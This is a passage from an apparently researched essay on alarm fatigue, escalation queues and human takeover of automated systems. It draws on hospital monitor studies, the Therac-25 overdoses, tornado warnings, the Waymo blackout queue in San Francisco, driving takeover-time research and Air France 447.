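Nurses with more patients also took longer to respond, 3.5 minutes with one patient and 10.6 with more than two. Responses slowed a little with each hour of the shift. Nurses in their first year took 4.4 minutes and more experienced nurses took 8.8, which could mean that years of alarms had made the experienced nurses less sensitive to them, or that they had learned that most alarms meant little.

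So the larger study supports inference and overload more than desensitisation. This is only partly reassuring for a crisis, because in a surge fewer nurses can care for just one patient, and a new disease may kill through changes that experienced nurses have learned to discount.

### Reminders on a doctor's screen

Bedside alarms and alerts in electronic health records have different triggers and call for different actions. Xie, Liu and He (2026) argue for treating them separately in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*. Health record alerts are easier to study in bulk because every click is recorded.

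Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, used such records to test whether overload or desensitisation better explains alert fatigue. The 112 primary-care clinicians they studied, in and around New York, received nearly 1.3 million reminders between 2010 and mid-2013, such as prompts to offer a vaccine. Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, with the likelihood of acceptance falling by 30% for each additional reminder per visit. At that rate, a clinician who accepted 20 in 100 reminders would be expected to accept 14 in 100 with one more reminder per visit, and about 10 with two more.

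About a quarter of reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year. Acceptance was also a tenth lower for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats. Ancker and colleagues treat repeats as a source of overload, but a doctor who has already considered and rejected a reminder learns little from seeing it again, so ignoring it may also be reasonable.

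Two other findings complicate the case for overload. Clinicians who saw more patients accepted reminders about as often as those who saw fewer, although patients per year is a crude measure of how rushed a visit is. Clinicians who received more drug-safety alerts per visit accepted more reminders, whereas a simple limit on attention would have the opposite effect. The study compared clinicians' averages, so it can't show that adding a reminder to a particular visit makes the doctor ignore the others.

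Ancker and colleagues looked for desensitisation by following 46 clinicians' responses to six new reminders, each in use for at least six months. Acceptance did not decline over time. Embi and Leonard (2012) did find a decline in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*. They randomly assigned physicians to receive alerts about patients who might suit a clinical trial, and followed the responses of 178 of them for 36 weeks. The response rate started at about 50% and fell by 2.7% every two weeks, according to Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials*, but was still between 30% and 40% at the end. Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations* adds that referrals to the trial fell faster than responses.

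These alerts were assigned at random, but the decline is a trend among the physicians who received them, so time may not be its only cause. Physicians may have run short of suitable patients they hadn't already considered. Requests to help with research may also lose their appeal sooner than prompts about a patient's own care, though the evidence on the other side comes from only six reminders. Even if desensitisation caused the whole decline, it was slow. The physicians became between a fifth and two-fifths less responsive over eight months, while in Ancker's data a single extra reminder per visit was associated with a 30% drop.

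### Feeling tired of alarms, and dismissing them

Much of the research on alarm fatigue can't separate these explanations because it doesn't measure responses. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and found 27 ways of measuring alarm fatigue, 16 of them questionnaires or scales. Many of the publications defined alarm fatigue loosely or not at all. One study found more fatigue among staff with over ten years' experience, while others found less among more experienced staff. A high questionnaire score doesn't establish that patients are at risk, because a nurse who feels worn out by alarms may still respond quickly to the important ones.

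Research on screen alerts has a similar gap. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found that only one of 22 systematic reviews had a working definition of alert fatigue. That review used the number of alerts as a proxy, which measures the supposed cause of fatigue rather than fatigue itself.

A more common measure is the override rate, the share of alerts that people dismiss. Ancker and colleagues cite rates between 49% and 96%, but override rates don't show whether people dismissed the right alerts. Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat* reports that outpatient clinicians around Boston dismissed 52% of about 157,000 alerts, and that 53% of those dismissals were clinically appropriate. Out of every 100 alerts, then, clinicians dismissed about 28 appropriately and 24 inappropriately. Only three of the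 reviews that Ray and colleagues examined reported whether dismissals were appropriate.

Knowing which dismissals were wrong can also change the remedy. Ray and colleagues describe a study in which doctors were more likely to dismiss drug-interaction alerts inappropriately than other kinds, though these weren't the alerts they dismissed most often overall. General fatigue should have led doctors to dismiss all kinds at similar rates. They may instead have underestimated drug-interaction alerts because the alerts were poorly designed. If so, showing the severity of the danger more clearly would help, while cutting the number of alerts might hide real dangers. Ray and colleagues propose a stricter test for alert fatigue, which requires a large and lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses from a known baseline.

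### When a deadly fault looks like a harmless one

Learning to dismiss alarms is most dangerous when serious and trivial faults produce the same kind of message. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the machine paused after a fault that the software classed as minor, and the operator could resume treatment by pressing the P key, up to five times before the machine required a full reset. The messages were often just the word "malfunction" and a number, which the operator's manual didn't explain. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

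In July 1985, a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped five seconds into a treatment, and its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The operator pressed P to proceed, as was standard procedure, and the machine stopped again. She repeated this until the machine locked after the fifth pause. A technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical single treatment.

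In Tyler, Texas, the following March, the display showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the prescribed one. The operator pressed P while her patient, already burned, was getting up from the table to find help. She couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He died five months later from complications of the overdose.

An operator involved in one of the accidents testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions. That sounds like desensitisation, but her testimony also gave reasons to infer that a malfunction was harmless. Malfunctions were common, most had nothing to do with patients' safety, and her instructors had taught her that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible. Given what she knew, resuming treatment was reasonable. She couldn't tell from the message that this fault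 was different. The Philadelphia nurses, by contrast, responded quickly to alarms for lethal rhythms.

Three weeks after the first Tyler accident, the same operator saw Malfunction 54 again with another patient. The intercom was working this time, so she heard a loud noise and the patient moaning, and she rushed in instead of pressing P. The machine had already delivered the overdose, and the patient died three weeks later.

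After the Hamilton accident, the Canadian regulator asked the manufacturer to make dose-rate malfunctions end treatment, so that operators could no longer resume it just by pressing P. Instead, the company cut the number of permitted retries from five to three. That limit could not have prevented the first Tyler overdose, which began before the operator pressed P, or stopped her from pressing it once afterwards. Software agents that ask permission for every routine step may encourage a similar habit of approving without checking.

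### False tornado warnings

Weather forecasters have long worried that false alarms make the public complacent. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false, other things being equal. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas, there were 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. Longer warning times reduced casualties by about the same amount. Forecasters who issued more warnings to catch more tornadoes might therefore save no lives overall.

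In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people within a month of severe weather how they had responded to warnings, which the casualty records don't show. The actual share of false alarms in a county predicted whether people had taken protective action, but not how common they thought false alarms were.

This makes it less likely that residents deliberately judge warnings by the local record of false alarms. Nobody announces afterwards that a tornado warning was false, so residents may have only a vague idea of that record. They might still respond to experience they can't quantify, or the counties might differ in some other way that affects both warnings and behaviour.

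A later study contradicted the link with behaviour. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that neither the actual share of false alarms in a county nor the number of warnings predicted protective action. People thought warnings were more accurate than they were. Those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter, which is hard to reconcile with any of the three explanations. Much of the earlier research that Trainor and colleagues review, including work on hurricanes and floods, also found no effect from false alarms.

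The case that false warnings lead to deaths therefore rests mainly on the casualty records, and nobody has convincingly shown how the effect would work. People should also be readier to respond to tornado warnings than to hospital alarms. A warning that is right one time in four has a far better record than the ward monitors in Philadelphia, and taking shelter often takes only a few minutes. Faulty alarms may also distress people rather than make them indifferent. Nautilus reports that the city of Carnation declared a state of emergency in August 2023, after the sixth failure of the alarm for a Seattle-owned dam. Its mayor said that many residents were still traumatised by the first event.

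### Does cutting alarms improve the response?

Reducing the number of alarms is fairly easy. On general medical and surgical wards, lowering the blood-oxygen level that triggers an alarm from 88% to 80% can cut those alarms by 88%. Waiting 15 seconds before sounding can remove 71% of the rest, leaving three or four of every 100 original alarms. But the monitor would stay silent for a patient whose oxygen had really fallen to 82%, and a count of alarms can't show whether that patient needed help.

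There is little good evidence that people respond better to the alarms that remain after others are removed, as they should if inference or overload explains weak responses. Ron and colleagues studied two intensive care units in Israel that let nurses set the limits for monitor alarms, a job previously reserved for doctors. Observers recorded whether staff reacted to an alarm in any way, even by looking up. The response rate rose from 65% to 69% in the children's unit, a change that could be due to chance, and stayed at 50% in the adult unit. These rates exclude alarms the researchers judged irrelevant, so staff in the adult unit showed no visible reaction to half of the rest. Yet 75% of nurses in the adult unit and 90% in the children's unit reported more confidence in setting limits.

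*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* found a somewhat larger effect from a manual on managing alarms. Intensive-care nurses responded effectively to 39% of alarms before they received the manual and 47% afterwards. An effective response meant checking the alarm, interpreting the patient's signs and then dealing with the cause or informing a doctor. Both studies compared staff before and after, so other changes in the units could explain some of the difference.

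Removing screen alerts has had similarly modest results. In *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 81% of physicians reported feeling overwhelmed by the number of alerts, and 55% admitted dismissing some without reading them. The researchers removed two types of non-critical alert, about 13,000 a month, and found no significant change in prescribing. The removed alerts probably had little effect on prescribing, which is a good reason to remove them, but the result doesn't show that doctors paid more attention to the alerts that remained.

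A falling override rate wouldn't show that doctors had become more responsive to alerts either. Suppose doctors accept 10 of every 100 alerts and dismiss 90. If the hospital removes 50 of the alerts they always dismiss, the override rate drops from 90% to 80%, even though doctors treat every remaining alert as before.

None of these three studies reported whether patients fared better. Even the more direct test, whether staff respond faster to alarms that need action, would take many hours of observation. The larger Philadelphia study found one actionable alarm for every 11 hours of video, so a trial comparing 200 actionable alarms under the usual settings with 200 under settings that produce fewer alarms would need about 4,400 hours.

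## What happens when many cases escalate at once?

People can answer only so many alarms at a time, even if they take every one seriously. Robotaxis are a clear example, because a small team answers questions from a whole fleet. In February 2026, the driverless taxi company Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, according to its *advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026). When a car's software is unsure what to do, it escalates by sending the assistants a question. They usually answer promptly, since few cars need help at the same moment.

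### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of its two state regulators, that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. A Waymo car can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns, but its software sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go, and the car waits until someone answers.

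By Waymo's account, this worked for the first few hours. From about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stood still at dark junctions, which added to the traffic jams. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and began parking the cars or calling them back to its depots.

Over the whole period the fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help, though Waymo notes that the help may not always have been necessary. Some of these stops had nothing to do with dark signals and happened in ordinary congestion or because other drivers behaved erratically. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the other cars, at least 63 according to a summary of a March 2026 city hearing by SFCTA, the county transportation authority. The summary also mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that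 seems to be the number of stops, not cars.

City officials described a worse day. Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs the city's Department of Emergency Management, told the hearing that trouble with the cars began almost immediately. The Voice of San Francisco reported that her department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. SFCTA lists at least three cars that hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. The summary does not record whether these delays injured anyone. A Waymo manager conceded that the company "did not perform well", according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

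Accounts differ on when and why Waymo suspended the service. According to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a reprinted San Francisco Chronicle article, the pause began at 6 pm. Mayor Daniel Lurie had first texted Waymo's co-chief executive at 5:46 pm about a car blocking a fire engine, and he later said that the company took its cars off the road at his request. At 8:24 pm she replied that the places he had reported had been clear since before 7. By contrast, a Waymo director told the hearing that the company suspended service because the power company's estimates for restoring electricity had proved too optimistic. In all of these accounts, the surge had lasted nearly an hour before the service stopped. The streets took longer to clear, partly because Waymo let trips in progress continue.

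The filing gives neither the number of requests nor the time an assistant spends on each, so it is hard to tell how overloaded the assistants were. A rough calculation suggests that the total work was manageable. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later. If every crossing had needed a 30-second check, the checks would have taken about 58 hours in total, or 50 minutes for each of 70 people with no other cars to help. So the requests may have arrived close together, or each may have taken much longer than 30 seconds.

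Waymo may also have assigned the requests badly. Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, raised this possibility in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* soon after the blackout. He had noticed that companies across the industry lacked good systems for sorting and assigning requests when there were too many to answer, and he warned that a poor system could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would. Waymo has since told the city that it is creating a form of triage.

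### How a queue gets out of hand

Suppose ten agents take an average of 30 seconds per request, so that together they can answer 1,200 an hour. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposed design for controlling AI agents, uses a standard formula for the average wait:

average wait = P(all agents are busy) / (capacity − requests per hour)

The probability comes from Erlang C, a calculation engineers first used for telephone exchanges. It assumes that requests arrive independently and that the time each one takes varies at random.

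| Requests per hour | Chance of having to wait | Average wait | Share waiting over two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 4% | 0.2 seconds | Almost none |
| 1,140 | 83% | 50 seconds | 11% |
| 1,500 | Certain, once a backlog forms | 15 minutes after an hour, and rising | All, after the first eight minutes or so |

From the first row to the second, the number of requests less than doubles, but the average wait becomes more than 200 times as long. At 1,140 requests an hour, the agents are busy 95% of the time, and about 125 requests an hour would wait more than two minutes. If those requests came from stationary cars, each wait would be long enough to count as a stop in Waymo's filing.

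Above 1,200 requests an hour, the wait keeps growing. At 1,500, the backlog grows by 300 an hour, so after one hour a new request has 300 others ahead of it and waits 15 minutes. The delay also outlasts the surge. If requests then fall to 600 an hour, the agents need half an hour to clear the backlog, and if they fall only to 1,140, it takes five hours.

In a real fleet, the backlog can't grow forever because a waiting car sends no further requests, but the stopped cars hold up traffic. For example, if 800 cars each need an answer after every ten minutes of driving during a blackout, and ten agents can release 200 cars every ten minutes, only about 200 cars are moving at any time. The other 600 are stopped, each waiting about half an hour for an answer.

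A sensible company could end up there by planning for ordinary days. On such a day, each of those 800 cars might request help once every 80 minutes, or 600 requests an hour in total. If the requests are independent, the hourly total will rarely exceed 675, and ten agents seem more than enough. The total is even more predictable for larger fleets. It typically varies by about 4% from hour to hour at 600 requests and by only 1.3% at 6,000, so a growing company appears to need fewer agents per car.

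During a blackout, all the requests have the same cause. Every car needs help eight times as often, and answering promptly would take more than 40 agents. A larger fleet no longer smooths out demand, because ten times as many cars would need ten times as many extra agents.

Congestion can also create more work. Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others, so a car could remain stuck even after an agent approved its next move. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a similar loop in office work, where teams handle tasks by hand or check an AI's drafts, and errors the reviewer misses come back as new tasks. Using AI relieves an overloaded team only if reviewing a draft and fixing any missed errors take less time than doing the task by hand.

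Suppose a task takes ten minutes by hand, while reviewing an AI draft of it takes four. One draft in five contains an error that the reviewer misses and that later takes 20 minutes to repair. Using the AI then takes eight minutes on average, which saves two minutes per task. If a crisis doubles the share of drafts with missed errors, the average rises to twelve minutes, and using the AI lengthens the queue.

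### Ways to absorb a surge

Here is how several remedies would work for the same ten agents facing 1,500 requests an hour.

| Remedy | Wait for a new request after an hour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 minutes | |
| Four more agents from the start | 12 seconds | Trained people must be on standby |
| 300 urgent requests an hour go first | 4 seconds if urgent, 20 minutes if not | Someone must know which are urgent |
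| One answer covers 1,000 identical requests an hour | Under 0.1 seconds | A wrong answer reaches every car |
| A higher threshold, so the cars decide 400 cases an hour themselves | 26 seconds | The cars make more mistakes |
| A better fallback, such as parking at the kerb | 15 minutes, but out of the traffic | The car must manage it without help |

Surge staff have to arrive early. If the four extra agents start half an hour late, 150 requests are already waiting and the enlarged team needs 50 minutes to clear them. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to make sure companies have backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). At the March hearing, Waymo declined to say when it would increase its capacity.

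Giving urgent cases priority adds no capacity, so everyone else waits longer. It also depends on information that the system may lack. Firefighters could see which robotaxi was in their way, but their dispatchers were on hold and could not pass that on. The mayor reached Waymo's executives almost at once, which helped with the handful of places he named, but calls like his would not work for sorting hundreds of requests.

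Waymo's fixes mainly give many cars the same answer. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so the cars there have an explanation for the dark signals and send fewer requests for confirmation. It has also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, so that staff can respond sooner. In the example, every ten minutes saved would avoid a backlog of 50 requests.

The case for the regional flag is strong if the confirmations rarely prevented a mistake. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the cars could have avoided the jams if Waymo had let them proceed without confirmation. Waymo has described the confirmations as a precaution from its early deployment. But neither its blog post nor its filing gives a figure for how often an assistant told a car not to go, so outsiders can't judge how much safety Waymo gives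 up by having its cars request fewer confirmations.

A blackout flag also does little in other kinds of emergency. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reported that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026. During heavy rain on 18 November, the cars blocked flooded intersections until Waymo paused the service at about 11 am (Engadget, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). The alert Waymo described to the regulator counts requests about dead signals, so it might not respond to either problem.

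Waymo has since tried pausing service before the surge. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the company announced a pause on 23 November because storms were forecast. Cars in the depot can't block junctions or join a queue. But passengers lose their rides in bad weather, and the harm would be far greater in an evacuation if many people had come to depend on robotaxis. Smith has called for emergency plans that account for such dependence.

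A moving threshold keeps the service running but changes which cases reach a person. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, prove in a mathematical model that the best threshold rises with the backlog, because each new case delays those behind it. This is the delay term in the earlier cost rule, recalculated as the queue changes. They also prove that the threshold should fall when the AI becomes less reliable, if the added harm from its errors outweighs the added harm from congestion. The model assumes that human reviewers make no mistakes and that the system knows when the AI has become less reliable. Either assumption could be wrong in a crisis.

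Wang and Rachev also identify a point beyond which no threshold works. If the cars can't safely decide 1,300 of the 1,500 requests an hour, ten agents can't keep up without letting some unsafe decisions through. The operator must then add people or reduce the number of cases. But their test compares capacity with the long-run average, so a system can pass it and still fail in an emergency. Twenty-three hours at 600 requests and one hour at 1,500 average about 638 an hour, roughly half of what the agents can handle, but the wait still reaches 15 minutes by the end of the busy hour.

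### When nobody answers in time

Besanson proposes comparing the average wait with the time during which an action can still be undone. If the wait is longer, the escalation comes too late. In one of his examples, a software agent tries to issue a purchase order for €50,000 or more. A manager has ten minutes to approve it, and the order is refused if the manager doesn't respond. Approving unanswered requests instead would remove the safeguard when the queue was longest.

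The average wait is too lenient a test, though. At 1,140 requests an hour, the average wait is 50 seconds, well under the two-minute limit, but one request in nine still waits longer than that limit. An operator should also look at the slowest answers.

Refusing by default suits purchase orders because the agent can usually send the order later, but a robotaxi that refuses to move may block an ambulance. Smith argues that pausing in a traffic lane, in a way that a human driver would not, shouldn't count as reaching a safe state. By his reasoning, a car that does this while it waits for help arguably belongs in a lower class of automation than robotaxi companies claim. A car that could pull over to the kerb on its own would wait just as long for an answer but do much less harm.

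An outage in the Chinese city of Wuhan showed how badly stopping on the spot can work. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu stopped, some of them in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) describes a passenger who read on the car's screen that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came and the passenger eventually got out alone. Others were afraid to open the door into fast traffic, and Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local reports that some spent nearly two hours inside. Police reported no injuries.

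Baidu had still not published the cause of the stoppage when the service partly resumed in August, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on a Chinese news site, attributes the stoppage to a lost connection to Baidu's servers, which triggered an instruction to stop in place. If that is right, extra remote staff would not have helped, because the cars couldn't reach them. The column also describes a draft national standard under which a self-driving system must handle the situation by itself when communications or remote help fail.

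### Passing the burden to someone else

A company can shorten its queue by sending cases to the emergency services. In Waymo's first nine months in Austin, Texas, the city logged 99 calls about passengers who had fallen asleep, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders*. Remote staff try to wake the passenger through the car's speakers and look through its cameras. If the passenger doesn't respond, company rules often require staff to call 911. Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack when they can't tell whether the passenger is breathing. About 3% of such calls end with a trip to hospital. According to Austin officials, San Francisco had 250 similar incidents in 2025.

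These calls may still be justified, since someone who won't wake could be dying. But a taxi driver could have shaken most of these passengers awake, and the city now sends a crew instead. A company that considers only the consequences for itself will call more often than the city would like, because the city is the one that can't send that crew elsewhere. Tying up a crew does more harm in a citywide emergency, when the 911 queue may already be long.

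Sending someone nearby who isn't a paramedic would be cheaper. San Francisco's supervisors discussed having Waymo work with companies such as DoorDash, whose couriers could attend to stalled cars. A courier could presumably also wake a sleeping passenger, though dispatchers would still need to send an ambulance at once if the passenger might not be breathing.

California has tried to limit the burden on its emergency services. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, announced rules that require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds. Local officials can also declare an emergency zone, and a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of the message. The department will collect data on immobilised vehicles and set standards for remote staff. The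 30-second rule directly addresses the 53-minute hold. But the announcement mentions no limit on how long a car may wait for remote help, and a car that is still waiting may be unable to leave when ordered.

Regulators also need better figures on demand for remote help. US Senator Markey's office asked seven companies about their remote staff, and none disclosed how often those staff step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The office plans legislation on the qualifications and location of remote staff, communication delays and reporting. Waymo first withheld its count of stalled cars as a trade secret, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reported, and released the number of stops three weeks later. In the same filing it opposed any required response time for customer support,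 arguing that staffing needs change as fleets grow and cars learn to handle more on their own.

Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, wants regulators to demand proof that a fleet could cope with an earthquake. Such proof would have to include the expected peak number of requests, how long each takes to answer, and what the cars do if the link fails. San Francisco's mayor has also raised the Fourth of July gridlock with the state, according to *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026).

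Rules that penalise only waiting could push companies towards the opposite failure, in which a car can do harm by driving on when it should have stopped. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said the latest incidents on one freeway involved no injuries or collisions. Nothing in the report links the construction-zone incidents to the changes made after the blackout.

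## How much time does a person need to take back control?

A person who answers a call at once may still not be ready to act. Even if the flood town's forecaster answers a page within a minute, she still has to find out which gauges are rising, which roads the software has closed and how the rain has changed since she last looked. She has to do this within the time budget, which is the time between a call for human help and the moment when help is too late. The time budget may be hours in a flood, but only three seconds for the driver of a partly automated car.

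### Why supervisors are slow to take over

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains the problem with examples from industrial plants and cockpits. Even highly motivated people can't monitor a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it, so an alarm has to do it for them. When the alarm sounds, the operator must first work out what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to do this before taking control. But an operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm acts on very little information.

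The operator's skills may also have faded. A practised operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments. After a long period of only watching, she may overshoot and then overcorrect, and she may not know whether the swings come from the fault or from her own actions. Yet handling a fault usually takes more skill than normal running. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice. She suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand now and then for the same reason, according to The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*.

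In 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested the loss of awareness by giving people a navigation task and the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, which then failed. Those with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide what to do. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept. This is a reason to leave supervisors part of the work, although automation then saves less labour.

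Automation can also use up the time available to respond before anyone knows something is wrong. Bainbridge warned that a controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank leaks, for example, the controller may keep the level steady by pumping in more liquid. The reading looks normal until the pump reaches its limit, so the operator takes over when the leak is already large.

### What driving studies measure

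Most measurements of how long people need to take back control come from cars. With partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. With conditional automation, she may do something else until the car issues a takeover request.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in simulators. It measured takeover time from the request to take over, or from the hazard if there was no request, until the driver steered, braked or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds. Drivers took 1.3 seconds longer if they had been holding a device such as a phone, and one second less when they had to take over again.

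That average is a poor guide to how much time a car should allow. Drivers take longer to respond when they are given more time, and the slowest group, which averaged nearly 20 seconds, had a 60-second countdown. But the studies also make people look faster than they would be in practice, because the averages leave out drivers who never responded and many participants took over several times in one experiment, whereas a car owner might go months between requests. Zhang and colleagues also point out that crashes depend on the slowest drivers, not the average one.

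Takeover time is also a poor indicator of how well people drive afterwards. The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) tested 97 people in simulators at two universities. While the car drove itself, participants did things such as playing Tetris on a phone, reading a magazine or drinking water. After two to four minutes, the car prompted them to take over because it was approaching roadworks or because a traffic jam was clearing. Average takeover times were about 3 to 5 seconds, but one person who had been reading a magazine took 24.4 seconds.

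Some of the quick takeovers were poor. At one university, only 12% of the Tetris players fully stopped the game and put the phone away. Drivers at both sites rarely checked their mirrors. After 30 seconds, 17% of participants at one site and 10% at the other had still not slowed down for the roadworks or sped up with the traffic as the situation required. The researchers had told participants to take over when they felt ready and safe, without giving a deadline, so some of the slow ones may have been acting carefully.

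*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) defines the time budget as the driver's predicted takeover time plus a buffer. In ten experiments the paper compares, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to take over, and the researchers' recommended budgets left a further 6 seconds. A budget can also be too long, because a driver who sees nothing wrong may treat an early request as a false alarm.

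There is less evidence from real cars. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, with an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the simulators. But people who test cars for a manufacturer are probably watching for failures. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) also tested real cars, but its drivers were young, experienced and attentive, so it treats their takeover times as short reference values. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, studied takeover requests in real traffic jams, but their drivers were eight professional driving assessors. None of this evidence shows how long a distracted owner would take on a public road.

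### The Volvo test-track experiments

A driver can watch the road and still fail to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 76 people supervised a Volvo on a test track for half an hour while it followed another car. The automation, which the researchers simulated with the help of a safety driver in the back seat, was highly reliable. Then the car in front suddenly changed lane and revealed a garbage bag or a stationary dummy car. The Volvo did not brake or give a warning. Twenty-one of the drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

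Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used the videos to time each driver's reactions. The car in front moved aside when the object was about 60 metres, or three seconds, away. Drivers could also have glimpsed the object from a crest several seconds earlier. The researchers had told everyone to supervise the car and intervene when necessary, for example if there was an object in the lane. They required 30 of the drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but this did not make them respond sooner. Some of the drivers who crashed never touched the wheel.

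Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. They delayed because they didn't understand that they had to intervene, and a rule that drivers keep their eyes on the road or their hands on the wheel doesn't fix that. Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed, but they gave those ratings after the event, so the outcome could have influenced their answers. People on a test track may also assume that the researchers won't let them get hurt, so the crash rate could be lower on a public road.

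Half an hour, however, is a short time to become complacent. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Volvo's Pilot Assist as at the start. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) found that drivers in a simulator responded to hazards later with hands-off partial automation than when driving themselves, which left them less time to avoid a collision.

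A timely takeover request can make a large difference. In another test-track experiment, 17 drivers received a request before the car in front moved aside to reveal roadworks. All of them switched off the automation well before the roadworks, whether it had been driving for a short or a long time, and none crashed. The experiment was small, but it suggests that the lack of a takeover request from the Volvo was a large part of the problem.

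### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. About ten minutes after the captain left the cockpit to rest, the autopilot disconnected and two copilots had to fly the aircraft manually. The *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, describes what happened next.

| Time since the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
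|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Ice crystals have probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings disagree. The copilot on the right takes the controls and raises the nose. |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds. |
| 31 seconds | The airspeed on the left-hand display becomes valid again. |
| 45 seconds | The other copilot starts calling the captain. |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning begins to sound continuously. The copilot at the controls raises the nose again. |
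| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recording ends. |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The crew never recovered from the stall, and everyone on board died.

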